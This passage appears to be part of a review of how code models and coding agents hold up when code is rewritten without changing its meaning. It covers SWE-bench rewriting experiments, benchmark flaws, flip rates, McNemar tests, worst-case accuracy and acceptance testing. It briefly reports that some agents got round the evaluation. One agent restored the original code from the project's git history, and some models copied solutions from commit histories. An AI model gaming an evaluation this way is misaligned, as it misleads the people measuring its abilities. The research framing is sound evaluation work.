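This is good evidence, but a test suite covers only the code it runs and the inputs it tries. If the tests for a function only add numbers, they can't detect that a swap would break it for text. The agents also received repositories with several changes at once. Many of these repositories came from other projects, and the researchers did not rerun the test suites on each one. They argue that a chain of meaning-preserving changes also preserves meaning. That is true if every change is safe on any code, including code that another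 change has rewritten. Tests on three otherwise unmodified projects cannot establish this. If a change did break something, the agent could fail a hidden test even though its repair was correct, and the measured loss would be too large.

### Twenty runs on each side

For each rewritten version, a program randomly chose three of the 14 changes and the files to apply them to, then changed 70% of the suitable places in each file. The chosen files always included those that the developers had edited in their own repair. The changes targeted a median of about 7% of the lines of code on SWE-bench Verified and 8% on SWE-bench Pro.

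The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B in two scaffolds, using 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line and keeps everything in one growing record. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can pass work to subagents. Each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark was one of 16 configurations. In each configuration, the agent attempted every issue 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs across all configurations.

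So many runs were necessary because a single failure on rewritten code doesn't show that the rewriting caused it. Suppose an agent repairs an issue in 80% of its attempts, whether the code is original or rewritten. If it tries each version once, it has a 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of succeeding on the original and failing on the rewritten one. Across 54 such issues, the rewriting would appear to hurt the agent on about nine and help it on about nine others.

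In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. Each agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words.

Running an agent once on each of 20 versions may seem worse than running it five times on each of four, but it gives a more precise average. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is:

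(Kσ² + ν) / R

Here σ² measures how much the chance of success varies between versions, and ν measures how much results vary, on average, between runs on the same version. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the versions and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, so that σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.12. With 20 runs, the typical error is about 9 percentage points if each run uses a new version and about 13 if four versions get five runs each. But one run per version isn't enough to tell whether a particular version is hard.

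### Small losses on average

The agents solved fewer issues after the rewriting in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest mean drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the averages over the four models:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Solved in original (%) | Drop after rewriting (points) |
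|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05 | 1.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20 | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35 | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33 | 3.65 |

Many of these losses are near the limit of what such a study can detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of a full 500-task benchmark, or 4,500 attempts, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 runs. Each configuration here had at most 560 attempts on either side of the comparison.

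With 16 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all six significant drops. It could explain most of the results for single issues, because only 14 of the 432 combinations of issue, model and scaffold showed a significant change, and chance could produce up to about 22. The overall direction is more convincing, since success rates fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79.

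Three issues account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, including a 50-point drop on one of them. Without those three, the mean drop would be about 2.5 points. But MiniMax in OpenCode solved one issue from the plotting library seaborn 55 points more often after the rewriting. Mahmud and colleagues warn against treating this as an effect of the project, because it was the only seaborn issue in the sample.

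### A ranking that changes with the scaffold

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. The benchmark also mattered. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost the most of any model in mini-SWE agent but the least on the same issues in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged" frontier and conclude that robustness depends jointly on the model, the scaffold and the code.

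Some of the jaggedness is probably noise. Ten of the 16 drops can't be told apart from zero, and a ranking based on such small numbers would change if the researchers repeated the experiment. Qwen's swing of more than five points is harder to dismiss as noise. The results don't support the idea that a model stable in one scaffold will be stable in another.

The researchers also conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust, since its average drop was smaller on both benchmarks. But the difference on SWE-bench Verified is only half a point, and the largest drop in the study occurred with the simpler scaffold.

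An ordinary leaderboard would show none of this. Mahmud and colleagues ranked the models by number of issues solved, and the order was the same before and after the rewriting in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark. In the fourth, two models with almost equal scores swapped places.

### Extra work and wrong turns

Even when the agents solved an issue, the run often cost more after the rewriting. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more across all eight configurations, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode cost 8.8% to 12.6% more, and mini-SWE agent cost about the same as before. Some of the extra cost may come from longer files rather than confusion, because the rewriting adds length and model use is billed by the token.

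The researchers read the records of 20 runs to find out what went wrong. In one, Opus searched for a keyword from the issue and was misled by the decoys it found. In another, Kimi was working on the testing tool pytest when one of the project's tests failed. The code contained a message that the rewriting had split in two, as in `"conn" + "ection"`. Kimi blamed the split text rather than its own edit and submitted a wrong repair.

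Opus sometimes tidied the rewritten code while making its repair, which meant more edits and more chances to break something. MiniMax, working on the web browser qutebrowser, saw in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version before making its final changes. Agents had done this so often in early trials that the researchers limited the number of decoys. An agent that undoes the rewriting is no longer being tested on rewritten code, so its success makes the measured loss smaller.

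One issue was difficult for a reason unrelated to the rewriting. Its description required a change that would break an existing test but also prohibited changing the tests. Three models repeatedly went over this contradiction without making progress. The researchers chose most of the 20 runs for their unusual features, so the examples show how agents can fail but not how often each kind of failure occurs.

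### How reassuring the small losses are

The fault finders tested in 2025 missed 78% of the faults they had found before, whereas most of these agents lost a point or two. Part of the difference comes from how the studies were designed, because the 78% includes run-to-run variation, while Mahmud and colleagues measured that variation and subtracted it from the agents' losses. Agents can also search the code and run it, which gives them a chance to correct a misreading.

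A smaller experiment supports this. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 25 tasks from two Java projects, after renaming about 900 classes, methods and variables per task. In some versions he also restructured loops and conditions or reordered the methods. He found no general drop in performance, and Claude Code's success rate rose, though both agents tended to explore the code more. But the variation between runs was often larger than the effect he was looking for, so he concludes only that the agents are "most likely robust" in practice.

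Mahmud and colleagues interpret their numbers more cautiously, as lower bounds. Their program chose its edits without checking whether they confused the agent, and someone who did check could do more damage, as the search for harmful variable names did with code2vec. But the numbers are lower bounds only for this worst case, not for everyday differences between codebases. Few programmers fill their code with double negatives or name methods after a future bug report, so ordinary variation might well do less harm.

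Heavier rewriting can do more damage even without such a search. Chen and colleagues renamed a repository's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote the part around the bug. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. When they tested each change separately on three models, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, so their agents could still navigate by the familiar names of files and classes.

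Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini on the 110 bugs from after the model's release, and rewriting the repositories didn't change its score. They take this as a sign that rewriting removes familiar clues without making the repairs themselves harder. This is rather weak evidence, because the model solved only 19 of these bugs. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five bugs.

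### Faults in the benchmarks

Both benchmarks have serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. The hidden tests for one issue in the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the issue description.

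OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests are too strict, some task descriptions are vague or misleading, and some tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

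Comparing the same issue before and after the rewriting partly removes this problem. A test that wrongly rejects a certain repair does so in both versions, so it lowers both success rates and cannot create a difference by itself. The same is true of a contradictory description, although it makes the results noisier. Tests that reject every reasonable solution should be rare, because the researchers chose only issues that Opus had already solved.

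Weak tests are a bigger problem for the comparison because they can hide damage from the rewriting. If the rewriting leads an agent to a sloppier repair that still passes, the success rate stays the same. Copying a solution from the commit history also hides damage, since the agent hardly needs to understand the code.

Comparing results on the original and rewritten repositories also doesn't control for what a model remembers about a benchmark's repositories. If the rewriting makes that memory harder to use, the success rate falls even though the agent understands the code as well as before. If the memory is still usable, it can help the agent repair code that would otherwise have confused it.

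The choice of issues also limits the results. The significance tests apply only to these 54 issues, not to others like them, and issues that Opus could already solve provide little evidence about harder ones, where a misleading clue might matter more. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with newer versions, and if changing the scaffold is enough to change how the models rank, changing the model could be too.

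## What the cases share and how to describe such a failure

The table compares the seven cases, which range from small networks that name Java methods to agents that repair whole repositories. Some entries in the last column give little more than the leading hypothesis.

| Task | Trigger | Size of effect | Models | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding overflows | Deleting code until the overflow is gone | Recall of 99.7%, signal-aware recall of 62.7% | Small networks, 2020 | Regularities in artificial training programs |
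| Naming methods | Renaming one variable | 17% of correct names became wrong with a fixed new name, 94% with searched ones | Small networks, 2018–2021 | Heavy reliance on variable names |
| Telling a vulnerability from its fix | The developer's patch | Models flagged faulty versions only 5 to 11 points more often than fixed ones | Fine-tuned language models, 2026 | Response to the kind of code instead of the fault, made worse by missing context |
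| Finding faults and judging programs | Comments, names, dead code | 78% of found faults missed on a second attempt; at most 4 points lost by the newest models on short programs | Language models, 2024–2026 | Misleading text for judges; partly lucky first answers for fault finders |
| Predicting outputs | New inputs, rewritten code, a longer prompt | From 99% to between 75 and 80% for GPT-5.2, at most 4 points for Gemini 3 Pro | Language models, 2025 | Unsettled: remembered answers or a difference in settings |
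| Working on unfamiliar programs | Changed rules, rare languages, newer bugs | From 73.5 to 24.8% for GPT-4 when lists counted from one | Language models and agents, 2023–2026 | Habits from familiar languages, and familiar benchmarks |
| Repairing repositories | Random rewriting of the code | Mean drop of up to 6.7 points | Agents, 2026 | Unsettled; decoys misled some searches |

In most of these cases, the ordinary test score did not reveal the problem. The overflow detectors had F1 scores of up to 99, and GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the published test. Agents that scored within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified were 88 points apart in rare languages. The exceptions are the detectors trained on GitHub code, whose accuracy of about 60% should have raised suspicion.

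Reliance on names and surface form also recurs, though names aren't always the main problem. They mattered most for code2vec, whose task was to produce a name. New names had little effect on the newest fault-finding models, which had more trouble with restructured conditions.

In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) looked for this reliance inside small networks that detect code clones or summarise code. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct a program's structure from a network's internal values. The networks had captured abstract features of the syntax that were useful for their task, but only a limited part of the language's full syntax. Adding parameters helped to some extent but also led to overfitting. This is consistent with models working from partial clues. However, a probe can show only that a network holds some information, and the network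 may not use it.

### Why the effects are hard to compare

Judging by the table, the effects have shrunk from most of the answers to a few points. Part of that trend comes from the way researchers counted:

- The 94% for searched variable names is the share of initially correct answers that an algorithm managed to spoil.
- The 78% for fault finders is the share of initially correct answers that were wrong on one further attempt.
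- The 6.7 points for agents are the fall in the average success rate, after subtracting gains from losses.

A study that retests only correct answers can find losses but no gains, so it will report a larger drop in accuracy than a study that retests every answer, even for the same model and the same edit.

A failure also can't always be attributed to the model alone. The repair agents' rankings changed with the scaffold, and Mahmud and colleagues found no pairing of model and scaffold with a significant drop on both benchmarks. A claim like "Qwen is robust to renaming" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scaffold and the benchmark.

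### A record for one failure

A short record with fixed entries would make such results easier to compare. This one describes the graph network that Suneja and colleagues tested on artificial s-bAbI programs:

| Entry | Overflow detector |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Delete tokens from a faulty C function while it still compiles and the network still labels it "buggy" |
| What the change preserves | Neither meaning nor label in the cases that count as failures: the overflow is gone, so the right answer is now "healthy" |
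| Evidence for that | A compiler and the static analyser Infer, with a comparison of the faulty lines where Infer disagreed with the known bug |
| Random or searched | Searched: each deletion had to leave the label unchanged |
| Direction of the error | False alarm on the shortened program |
| Frequency | 37% of the faulty functions in the test set |
| Repeatability | The trained network should return the same label each time; a follow-up with a new network and a stricter check found a larger gap |
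| Spread | Almost the same gap for two other architectures; 23 points on Juliet and 9 on GitHub code |
| Candidate cause | Regularities in the generated programs |
| Rival cause | The network labels any odd-looking program "buggy" |
| Test to separate them | Shorten sound functions in a similar way and count how often the network begins to flag them |

If the network began to flag a similar share of the correct functions once they were shortened, the code's oddness would be enough to explain the false alarms. If it rarely flagged them, something left over from the faulty functions must be causing the false alarms.

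The direction of the error needs its own entry because the same network raised false alarms and also missed an overflow. It missed the overflow after the researchers shortened a condition without changing what the program did. A record for that failure would read "preserves meaning", "missed fault" and, under frequency, "unknown", since it is a single example. A team that uses the detector to block unsafe code would worry about the missed fault, while a team that gets too many warnings would worry about the false alarms.

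The entry for evidence has to say how the two programs were compared, not just that they are equivalent. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematical result from 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Researchers therefore rely on partial evidence, such as unit tests, a static analyser or a person who reads both versions. If that evidence is weak, the apparent failure may be a correct response to a program whose behaviour really changed.

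Their experiment also illustrates why it matters whether someone searched for the edit. They tested a version of CodeBERT that compares two programs and returns a distance, ideally 0 for programs that do the same thing and 1 for programs that don't. The earlier studies in their comparison had used only eight kinds of edit in total, such as renaming variables and swapping loop types. Programs rewritten with these edits were an average distance of 0.243 from their originals.

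Hooda and colleagues then had a language model invent 20 new kinds of edit and write the software to apply them. An algorithm combined the edits, kept the combinations that confused the detector most, and used unit tests to discard those that broke the program. The average distance rose to 0.947. Programmers would rarely make one of the new edits, "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration", in ordinary work.

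Studies leave the last two entries open more often than the others. A good test for separating two suspected causes changes one and keeps the other fixed. The GPT-5.2 test with a longer prompt did this, since it left the programs unchanged.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

The frequency entry depends on what the tester counts. Take an invented detector that judges 200 functions, once as they are and once after a tester has renamed their variables:

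| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The accuracy drop compares the totals. The detector was right about 160 functions before and 156 after, so its accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, a drop of 2 percentage points. The flip rate counts every function whose answer changed, which is 14 + 10 = 24 functions, or 12%.

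With *n* functions, of which *b* turn wrong and *c* turn right, the two measures are:

accuracy drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

The drop subtracts the answers that turned right from those that turned wrong, while the flip rate counts both. If 50 answers had turned wrong and 50 right, the drop would be zero and the flip rate 50%. A manager who only wants to know how many functions the detector gets right can look at the drop, but the flip rate measures what a developer notices when renaming a few variables makes old warnings vanish and new ones appear.

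The second formula works here because a detector has only two possible outputs. A method-name predictor can also change from one wrong name to another, as code2vec often did, and those changes should also count toward its flip rate.

Neither measure by itself shows that the renaming caused anything. Suppose the tester resubmits the 200 original functions unchanged and nine answers differ from the first run, a flip rate of 4.5%. The renaming then accounts for an estimated 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 percentage points, or 15 functions, though nobody can tell which ones.

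The renaming very probably changed some answers, because chance alone is unlikely to produce the gap between 24 and 9. If renaming had no effect, the run on renamed code would just be another run, and a function that flipped in only one of the two comparisons would be equally likely to have flipped in either. Even in the least favourable case, where the 24 and the 9 have no function in common, a split that uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time.

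### What a McNemar test asks

Many studies use McNemar's test to assess an accuracy drop. It leaves out the functions the detector got right both times or wrong both times, and checks whether the remaining changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. In the example, 14 changes went one way and 10 the other. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 54% of the time, so there is no good evidence that renaming lowered the detector's accuracy. With 24 changes, the split would have to be at least 18 to 6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

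The detector may still be unstable, because the test measures the balance between gains and losses, not how many there are. It would show no sign of a problem with 50 gains and 50 losses.

Published results can hide the same thing. In an experiment by Spiess and colleagues on predicting outputs, Nemotron 14B, an open model from NVIDIA, predicted 549 of 800 outputs correctly with the original names and 529 with new ones. The drop of 2.5 points was not significant under McNemar's test. For a net loss of 20 not to be significant under that test, at least 90 or so of the 800 answers must have switched between right and wrong, with changes in both directions. Some of those switches may be run-to-run variation, which only a second run on the original programs would show.

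Significant results also need some caution. Spiess and colleagues made 28 such comparisons, two for each of 14 models, and treated each model as a separate experiment without correcting for the number of comparisons. Twelve were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Most of the twelve are therefore real, including both for GPT-5.2, but a borderline result for a small model could easily be luck.

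### Worst-case accuracy and ReCode

A tester can also make several variants of each program and give credit only if the model handles all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, introduced this kind of scoring as part of a benchmark for models that write code. (The strict robustness measure for GPT-5.2 applies the same idea to new inputs.) With *s* variants per program, the worst-case accuracy is:

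worst-case accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[the answer for variant *j* of program *i* is correct]

"Worst case" here means the worst of a random sample. The researchers didn't search for harmful edits, because they wanted the variants to look natural.

ReCode gives a model the beginning of a Python function, a description of its purpose and sometimes half of the solution. The model completes the function, and unit tests check the result. ReCode changes the description, the function's name, the half-finished code or its layout in more than 30 ways, such as paraphrasing the description, adding typing errors to it, inserting extra blank lines or replacing spaces with tabs.

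The table shows the results of CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest of the models they tested, on a set of 164 problems called HumanEval. All values are percentages. The last column counts problems that the model solved originally but failed in some variant, together with those that it failed originally but solved in some variant:

| What changed | Solved originally | Solved in every variant | Changed in either direction |
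|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5 | 12.8 | 35.4 |
| Function name | 30.5 | 21.3 | 19.5 |
| Structure and variable names | 54.9 | 15.9 | 47.0 |
| Layout | 54.9 | 35.4 | 25.0 |

For structure and variable names, the percentages correspond to 90 problems solved originally and 26 solved in every variant. The model therefore failed at least one variant of 64 problems it had originally solved, and it solved at least one variant of another 13 it had originally failed. These 77 problems make up the 47% in the last column.

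These results look disastrous partly because the scoring is severe. To get credit for a problem in the third row, a model had to solve up to 30 variants, five versions of each of six kinds of edit. A model with a 95% chance of getting each variant right would solve all 30 only about 21% of the time if its errors were independent. As with strict robustness, a worst-case figure means little without the number of variants tested. Wang and colleagues recommend five versions of each edit as a compromise between evaluation effort and coverage.

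A single faulty variant can also cause a problem to be wrongly counted as failed. Five people who knew Python compared a sample of original and edited problems, and for 90% of the pairs a majority thought that the edit had preserved the meaning exactly. If the other 10% did change the task, and such variants occurred at random, about 41% of groups of five variants would contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Typing errors in the descriptions probably account for much of the 10%, so the figure may be lower for edits to the code itself. A few faulty variants would affect an average over variants much less.

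The measures can rank models differently. When the researchers compared CodeGen models with 2 and 16 billion parameters, the larger model had higher worst-case accuracy on average (21.7% against 17.4%), but the share of problems whose result changed in either direction was also higher (35.9% against 27.9%). They see a risk of overfitting in the larger model. A simpler explanation is that it solved more problems to begin with, so it had more correct answers that could become wrong. They recommend reporting worst-case accuracy, the relative drop and the changes in both directions together, which prevents evaluators from choosing only the measure that favours the model they prefer.

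Wang and colleagues had each model always pick the most probable next token, which removes most of the variation between runs. A team testing a commercial model at its default settings usually can't rely on getting such consistent results. If the model is right 95% of the time on an unchanged program, it will be right five times in a row only about 77% of the time, so the team should compare five variants with five submissions of the original. The CodeGen results are far out of date, but the scoring method is still used. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), for instance, applies it to a system that translates C programs into Rust.

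### How much answers change on their own

The 4.5% in the worked example is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on the task. Scores for predicting outputs hardly changed when Gu and colleagues repeated the test, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical runs of one repair agent differed by up to 6 points.

Those figures for repeated runs describe total scores, and a steady total can hide many changes in individual answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, exactly one of two runs will be correct with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 9.5% for *p* = 0.95 and 50% for *p* = 0.5.

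The 20 runs per issue by Mahmud and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an agent's results vary between runs. On unchanged code, the simpler scaffold succeeded in 89% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 76% on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over the four models. At those rates, two runs on the same unchanged issue would disagree at most about 20% of the time on Verified and 36% on Pro. The true figures will be lower, because some issues are so easy that an agent solves them every time. But a flip rate of 15% after an edit, which would be alarming for a small detector, might be only normal variation between runs for an agent.

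Drawing any conclusion about a single issue takes many runs. Even with 20 attempts on each side, Mahmud and colleagues could detect only changes of roughly 25 points or more.

Variation between runs doesn't explain everything, though. After the rewriting, Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler scaffold took fewer steps on all 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified, by 20% on average, while its output per step more than doubled. These changes hardly affected how many issues the agent solved, so neither the accuracy drop nor the flip rate would reveal them. On SWE-bench Pro, the number of steps fell by only about 1%, so the reaction also depended on the benchmark.

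### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use the term "metamorphic testing" for tests that compare answers instead of checking each one. It helps when testers don't know the right answer but do know how two answers should be related. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees but may know that it equals the sine of 142.8 degrees, so a calculator that returns different values for the two must be wrong.

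For a code model, the usual relation is that the answer should stay the same after a meaning-preserving change. Suneja and colleagues count their deletion method as metamorphic testing, though it uses a different relation. If the detector still flags a shortened program, that program should still contain the original vulnerability.

Flip rates are practical for teams with private code, who usually don't know which of their functions are faulty. They would need to know this to measure an accuracy drop or worst-case accuracy, but measuring a flip rate takes only the functions, a tool that renames variables, and the model's answers before and after renaming. A low flip rate doesn't show that the answers are correct, though. A detector that flags every function has a flip rate of zero, and only a relation that requires the answer to *change*, as between a faulty function and its fixed version,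 would expose it.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) systematically reviews 45 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. It describes how the field moved from applying edits in a single pass to using the model's feedback to search for harmful ones. It criticises the field for covering a limited range of tasks and programming languages, lacking standard measures and paying little attention to human factors.

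The cases here support much of that criticism. Nearly all involve C, C++, Java or Python, almost no two measure the same quantity, and the main experiment on code judges had no human judges for comparison.

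## Testing a code model before it is trusted with code quality

In 2021 the IBM group asked for code models to be verified, which can mean three different things. A team can test the model on a sample of programs. This works for any model and any kind of edit, but it only estimates how the model will do on programs like those in the sample. A team can also try to prove that certain edits will never change the model's answer. A proof covers edits that nobody has tried, but only within a narrow, fixed set. Finally, a team can check each answer as it arrives, for instance by running something. The model's general reliability then matters less, but the check has to be repeated for every answer.

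### A guarantee for one or two renamed variables

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, offer a guarantee against renaming. Their method, ENBECOME, needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Make 100 copies of a function. In each copy, pick 90% of the names at random and insert, replace or delete characters in them, so that `env` might become `enQv`.
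2. Submit all the copies and take the majority label.
3. Use the size of the majority to calculate how many names an attacker could change without overturning it.

Suppose a function has seven names, and each copy scrambles six of them and leaves one intact. An attacker who renames *r* of the seven can affect a copy only if the intact name is one of those *r*, which is true of about *r*/7 of the copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, the method can assume with 99.9% confidence that at least 93.3% of all possible copies would get it. The majority is then safe as long as

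0.933 − *r*/7 > 0.5

which holds for up to three renamed variables.

The guarantee was weaker for real functions. In defect detection, it covered an average of 1.63 of a function's 6.55 names. Voting also helped beyond the guaranteed range, cutting the average success rate of three published attacks from 42.4% to 9.7%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9% to 62.2%, although this is described as a drop in the abstract. The guarantee is only that an answer will be stable, and more than a third of the answers were wrong.

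The calculation also holds only if scrambling erases the old name. `enQv` still resembles `env`, and a network could respond to the resemblance, so the attacker's choice of name could affect even the scrambled copies. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the formula suggests, and it doesn't cover misleading comments or dead code. Each function took 0.724 seconds instead of about 0.01, which is tolerable for a small network, but sending a hundred requests per function to a commercial language model would be expensive.

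### An acceptance test in nine steps

For most models and edits, a team has to rely on sampling. Take a team that wants a language model to review changes to its C code. The failures in the seven cases suggest a test along these lines:

1. Define the decision that the model will influence. A model that comments on changes can afford more false alarms than one that blocks them, and a model that replaces a reviewer can't afford to miss what the reviewer would have caught.
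2. Collect recent code from the team's private repositories, preferably written after the model's training data ends. Public code would partly test the model's memory.
3. Add pairs of real bugs and their fixes from the same repositories. Someone who knows the code should confirm that the fault is in the function itself, and that the model will receive enough context to recognise it.
4. Generate variants that behave the same as the originals, and check them by compiling them, running tests and reading a sample.
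5. Plan to submit the unchanged programs more than once, to measure run-to-run variation.
6. Run the team's existing static analyser on the same programs.
7. Write down the thresholds for passing before anyone sees the model's results.
8. Run the test, and if the model passes, start in advisory mode, where it can comment on a change but not block or approve it.
9. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompt or the scaffold.

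To make the variants, the team can copy Hooda and colleagues and have a language model write a small tool for each kind of edit, instead of asking it to rewrite each function. The team can then apply the edit to thousands of functions without calling the model again, and the tool will work the same way every time. The tools still need checking. On 1,000 Python programs, a generated renaming tool produced a changed program that passed its unit tests in 760 cases, compared with 989 for a handwritten tool. For exchanging loop types, the generated tool did better, with 706 against 621. Those programs came from programming contests and already had tests. Private code often has few tests, so simple edits that a programmer can verify by eye are safer.

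The comparison with the analyser should record which faults each tool finds, not just how many. Suppose the analyser finds 40 of 100 known faults and the model finds 60, with 25 in common. Using both would catch 75 faults. Replacing the analyser with the model would raise the total from 40 to 60, but the team would miss 15 faults it catches today.

The thresholds depend on the decision. Our team might require the model to flag at least 60% of the faulty versions and at most 10% of the fixed ones, and to find at least 15 faults that the analyser misses. It might also require that renaming add no more than 5 percentage points to the flip rate. These numbers are only illustrations, but it is important to choose the real thresholds early, because a test like this produces so many measures that almost any model will look good on one of them.

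Advisory mode provides information that no prepared test can, because faults will eventually turn up in code the model passed. The team should record every verdict so that it can count these faults. Reviewers may also pay less attention after reading the model's comments. To check this, the team could hide the comments on a random share of changes until the human review is finished.

The last step matters because test results from an old configuration are weak evidence about a new one, since the repair agents ranked differently when only the scaffold changed. The step is easy to neglect when the prompt changes but the model doesn't.

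### How many functions the test needs

Suppose renaming variables changes 5% of a model's answers. To estimate a rate *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

functions. For *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.02, that is 457. With only 100 functions, the estimate would be uncertain by more than 4 points either way, so the tester could hardly tell a rate of 2% from one of 8%.

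A language model needs a larger sample because some answers change even without an edit. Suppose 4.5% of the answers differ when the tester resubmits the same programs, and 9.5% differ after renaming. The tester then has to estimate the difference between two uncertain rates:

| Aim | Functions needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one flip, if the rate is 5% (95% chance) | 59 |
| Measure a 5% rate to within 2 points | 457 |
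| Measure a 5% rate to within 1 point | 1,825 |
| Detect a 5-point rise over a run-to-run rate of 4.5% (80% chance) | about 400 |
| Measure that rise to within 2 points | about 1,240 |

For a language model, 400 functions are a reasonable minimum and about 1,200 give a useful measurement. These figures hold only if the functions are independent. Functions from the same file share names and coding habits and may flip together, so it is better to take a few functions from each of many files.

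Most teams can find 1,200 functions, but confirmed bugs are scarcer. If a model flags 80% of the faulty versions in 50 pairs, the estimate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 pairs, the uncertainty falls to about 5.5 points. Thirty pairs are enough to reject a very poor detector, but a model that catches all 30 faults might still miss nearly 10% of similar ones.

### Confidence and abstention

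A model that is too unreliable to answer every question might still be useful if it left the decision to a person when it was likely to be wrong. This is called abstention, and it usually relies on a confidence score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

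expected calibration error = Σ (group size / *n*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a detector gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compares 13 ways of scoring a code model's confidence, such as the probability of the chosen label or the disagreement between separately trained copies of a model. The study covers seven fine-tuned models, from CodeBERT to a version of Qwen with seven billion parameters. One task was finding vulnerabilities in the Devign dataset, and the other was predicting whether a programming-contest solution is correct, gives a wrong output, runs too long or crashes.

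The calibration error reached 48.65% for vulnerabilities and 72.13% for contest solutions. Most of the larger error must come from confidence scores that were far too low, because CodeBERT, the model that produced it, was right on 84% of the contest solutions, so overconfidence could account for at most 16 points. The scores were also measures of mutual information, which isn't a probability. With the ordinary probability of the chosen label, CodeBERT's error was 9.7% for contest solutions and 14.6% for vulnerabilities, which is still too high for a team that treats a score of 90% as a 90% chance of being right.

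Rathnasuriya and Yang then recalibrated the scores by fitting a correction on separate labelled programs. In vulnerability detection, this reduced the error in one of CodeBERT's confidence scores from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but it hardly helped to decide which answers to accept. To measure that, they rejected the least confident answers first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones over all possible cut-offs. This average was about 75% both before and after the correction, compared with 63% when every answer was accepted.

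If recalibration lowers the confidence of one answer from 90% to 70% and another from 60% to 55%, the first still ranks above the second, so a team that accepts the most confident half of the answers will accept the same ones as before. Recalibration does make a fixed cut-off such as "at least 80%" more reliable, though it may show that no answer meets it. But a detector that reports 63% confidence for every function and is right 63% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain.

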